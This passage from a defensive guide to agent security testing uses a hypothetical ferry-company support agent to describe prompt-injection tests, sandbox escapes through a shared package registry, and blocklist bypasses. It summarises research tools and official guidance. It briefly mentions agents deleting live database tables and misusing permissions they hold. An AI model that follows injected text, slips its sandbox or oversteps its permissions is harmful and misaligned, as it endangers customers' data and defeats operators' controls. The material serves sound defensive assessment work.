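Some tests don't need the model. The tester can assume that hostile text has manipulated the model and directly make the request the model would then make, for example by running a script that tries to change the marked booking. If the change goes through, nothing outside the model blocks it. One attempt is usually enough, because ordinary software normally gives the same result each time.

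Other tests include the model. The tester submits a ticket that asks for the marked booking and checks whether the reply contains it. This helps estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, but a refusal doesn't prove there is a boundary, because the model might comply with a differently worded ticket. It therefore makes sense to start with the tests that exclude the model. They take less time and identify the limits that are missing altogether.

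### Testing combinations

The ticket tool is meant to send replies, and the sandbox is meant to let it reach the ticket service. But combined with the database credential, they let a customer obtain other people's bookings. Separate tests of the tool and the sandbox could both pass, just as separate reviews of the OpenClaw flaws could miss the path that combined them.

The tester should examine shared services closely. In the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, the sandbox blocked direct connections to the internet but let the agents use a package registry, a service that supplies software components. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the registry would make outside requests for the agents. The agents could also store data in it, so supposedly isolated runs could communicate. The ferry company's sandbox also allows a package registry, so the tester should check whether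 it forwards requests or stores anything the agent sends.

The number of combinations grows quickly as components are added. Six components form 15 pairs and 20 form 190, not counting longer chains. An assessor can work backwards from the three harmful effects and examine only the combinations that could cause one of them.

### How many trials are enough

An attack that fails against a model once may succeed against the same model later. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

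| Runs with no success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

An attack with a 0.5% success rate would fail in every one of 30 test runs about 86% of the time. More runs give a more precise estimate of the success rate, but only for the wording tested, and attackers can use different wording.

In *AGENT-FENCE*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested eight agent designs, all using the same model, against 14 kinds of attack. They used at least 30 runs to estimate how often each kind of attack succeeded. The average rate of security failures ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT, so a model's results on one platform may be a poor guide to its security on another. In two of the designs, preventing the agent from saving lasting memories reduced failures from poisoned search material and manipulated plans by up to 35%.

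The exact rates deserve caution. The tasks involved answering research questions, and some failures were wrong answers caused by hostile text, not harmful actions. The paper also seems inconsistent about prompt injection. Its abstract reports rates below 20% for prompt-based attacks under standard settings, but for all eight designs, its table gives direct prompt injection a label that requires a rate of at least 30%.

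Puppala and colleagues distinguish attacks that work under standard settings from those that need more permissive ones. The ferry company could make the same distinction by testing both the settings its developers normally use and the loosest ones they can choose.

### Retesting after changes

A good test result applies only to the setup that the company tested. NSA warns that an MCP server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without asking users for approval. It describes a demonstration in which a malicious server gave a harmless instruction when the user installed it, then switched to a hostile one after its second use, so a tester who tried the server once would have found nothing wrong.

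The ferry company should therefore retest when it changes the model, the platform version, an extension, a tool server, a credential or a permission. It should retest even after updates meant to improve security, since Claude Code's early Git check came back after Anthropic had removed it.

If the company only removes a permission, it mainly needs to check that the agent can still do its job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that narrowing a policy can't permit anything the old policy forbade, provided the rules keep the same meaning and the platform still enforces them correctly. Tests that don't involve the model are easy to automate, so the company can run them after every update.

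### Confirming that the effect is gone

The ferry company cancels the database credential and gives the agent read-only access to a copy of the database with invented names. Deleting the file that held the credential would not be enough, because another copy of the credential might exist.

The tester then tries to change the marked booking with everything the agent still has, including the test scripts, the ticket tool, the package registry and any other credentials on the machine. All these attempts fail. The agent also can no longer disclose real passengers' details in its replies to tickets, because it can't read those details.

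The only remaining way the agent could delete bookings is by writing website code that deletes them, which a developer would have to approve. The website would then run that code with its own access to the database. In case a developer does approve such code, the company should also keep backups that the website can't delete.

### What each method can show

Several kinds of tool can help with this work, but they provide different evidence.

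| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static scanning | A risky setting or piece of code exists | Whether an attacker can reach it |
| Tracing data to actions | Outside text can control a particular operation | Attacks that need several steps or weaknesses |
| Graph-based auditing | A path across several components works in a test | Paths missing from the graph, and each company's own credentials |
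| Red-team exercise | People can cause harm in a complete setup | Whether attacks that nobody tried would work |

Static scanning reads code and settings without running the agent. It is fast enough to cover thousands of projects, as in *Scanning the Harness*, and suits the inventory well. Tracing is slower but can show that an attacker's data reaches a dangerous operation, as TrustProbe did for skills.

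Graph-based auditing tries to find attacks that depend on several components. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, describe a tool that works as follows:

1. It analyses the agent's code and settings and draws a graph of the components and how they pass data and control to one another.
2. It marks possible weaknesses on the graph, using public vulnerability reports and its own scan of the code, and adds the agent's existing protections.
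3. It searches for paths from places where outsiders can supply text to operations that could cause harm.
4. A language model writes a test for each path, spread over as many as five turns of conversation.
5. The tool runs the test and checks for a violation defined in advance. Security experts then review the result.

AgentLens found 70 paths in five coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have received CVEs. It took about 40 minutes per agent. Lv and colleagues also compared it with AgentFuzz, which traces data to dangerous operations, and Agent Audit, a static scanner. They ran the comparison on Aider, a coding agent, and Langflow, a tool for building agents.

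| Target | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The other tools' failures show the limits of their methods. In Langflow, Agent Audit reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials. In Aider, AgentFuzz found 171 chains of function calls that led to sensitive operations, but none of the 30 messages it generated from the relevant chains reached such an operation. AgentFuzz looks for attacks that a single prompt can trigger, so it was at a disadvantage where an attack needed several turns.

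These comparisons don't count the vulnerabilities that all three tools missed, so Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 publicly known vulnerabilities in one version of OpenClaw. It found 15, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens used, found none in one attempt on its own and two in each of two others, so the graph and the tests seem to have contributed a lot. The model may have seen some of the public reports during training, but its poor results without AgentLens suggest that remembering them wasn't enough to find the vulnerabilities.

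The benchmark includes only flaws that already had CVEs, had clear consequences and could be reproduced on Linux. Much feature abuse never receives a CVE, so finding 75% of these flaws doesn't mean AgentLens would find 75% of the ways to abuse an agent. AgentLens also audits a product before anyone deploys it, so it could not detect that a ferry company had left a live database credential within the agent's reach.

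Some findings depend on what the user asks for. In one Aider case, a project file presented an internal network address as a source of documentation. The tester, playing the user, asked Aider to fetch that address, and Aider did so after the tester confirmed. Aider should have checked where the address led, and its failure to do so received a CVE. But the test gives little evidence of whether a stranger could have caused the request without the user's help.

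On Aider, five repeat runs each found seven or eight vulnerabilities. These runs reused the same graph, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the tool rebuilt the graph each time.

Red-team exercises, in which people try to attack a system as a real attacker would, can include approvals, staff and services that automated tools leave out. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and closely examines 22 that had published code, attack prompts or other materials. Most of the attacks in those 22 targeted the model's reasoning, memory or tools, and most involved a single agent. The studies paid less attention to attacks that persist, exploit people's dealings with agents or involve complex groups of agents. They also used different measures of success, which makes them hard to compare. Baek and colleagues note that they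 found these gaps in the studies they selected, and that the gaps may not apply to the whole field.

The rules of an exercise also affect what it can reveal. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, added a category for coding agents in Berlin in 2026. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, contestants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and attacks that needed an unsafe or permission-free mode didn't qualify. Contestants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, though the vendors already knew about some of them. These rules make sense for finding product defects, but they exclude the settings that let two agents delete live database tables in the case Salomon and colleagues described.

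### Five gaps in the research

The same July 2026 review covers 39 papers on execution security, meaning the controls between an agent's decisions and the computer it runs on. It identifies five gaps:

- Nobody in the review compared sandboxes with access controls on the same attacks. A company can't tell from this research which would protect it better, or how much it would gain by using both.
- Researchers seldom test new defences against known ways around real ones. A tool called ShellSieve examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were easy to get around, depending on the kind of bypass.
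- Separate groups of researchers study files or web pages that change after a check and MCP tools that change after approval. In both cases, the agent relies on a check that is out of date, so checking again immediately before use might help with both.
- The proposed controls assume that whoever wrote the policy made no mistakes.
- None of the access-control papers addresses overeager agents, which misuse permissions they legitimately hold.

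The fourth gap is especially important for an assessor. At the ferry company, the platform correctly enforced its rule about test scripts, but the rule was a mistake because the agent could rewrite the scripts. Testing enforcement alone would have missed this. The second gap is easier to close because, according to the review, others can use ShellSieve's bypasses in their own tests.

The fifth gap is real but easy to overstate, since an enforced permission can stop accidents as well as attacks.

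The review has a single author, who did not search exhaustively or repeat the experiments. The author also identified gaps partly from papers not citing one another, which is indirect evidence that nobody has done the work.

### What official guidance asks for

OWASP published a Top 10 list of risks for agentic applications in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* briefly defines the first entries, which include hostile content that changes an agent's goal, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of inherited credentials and compromised extensions. OWASP (2025) links these entries to real cases, such as a GitHub MCP attack that involved a compromised extension.

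The list is a good source of questions for an assessment. AgentLens uses it this way, with ten scanning routines based on its risks. But naming a risk doesn't establish what result would count as a pass. Neither does "least agency", the principle of giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Deciding how much autonomy an agent needs can be difficult, although Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's summary, describes the principle as simple.

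The US standards agency, NIST, is working on how to identify agents and control their access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project that would distinguish agents from people, link each agent's actions to the person who authorised it, and track where its data came from. The project would start with agents inside companies and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

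The draft consists mostly of questions. One is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, which is much the same problem as deriving a policy from a plain-language task. Another is how to decide whether a user may see an answer that the agent has assembled from several sources, since the combination could be sensitive even if each source is harmless alone.

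*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST says many of the problems people raised have troubled identity systems for decades. The agency's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and is still accepting feedback, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It plans a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories, which could give companies something to test against.

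NSA's guidance is the most practical of the three. Its advice on network scanning is close to a test because it names scanning tools and lists what to look for, such as servers that need no login. For many other controls, it explains what to install or record but not how to check that the control works. The tests below would provide some of the missing checks.

| Control | What the guidance specifies | A possible test |
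|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed tools | Operating-system features that can isolate a tool | From inside the tool, try to read a marked file it shouldn't reach |
| Filtered output | Checks for length, forbidden words and hidden instructions | Send varied marked text through the filter and count how much gets past |
| Signed messages | Signatures, expiry times and protection against reuse | Send an old message again and see whether the server rejects it |
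| Logs | The parameters and identities behind each tool call | Ask someone who didn't run a test to reconstruct it from the log |
| Least privilege | Only the access that a server requires | Remove one permission at a time and see whether approved tasks still work |

An assessor can also use the test for least privilege to check OWASP's least agency, by adding an approval step instead of removing a permission. The test can show that a permission is unnecessary, but a permission that the agent needs may still be too dangerous to grant. For example, the ferry company's agent could not investigate some faults without access to bookings, and the company had to decide that invented data was good enough.
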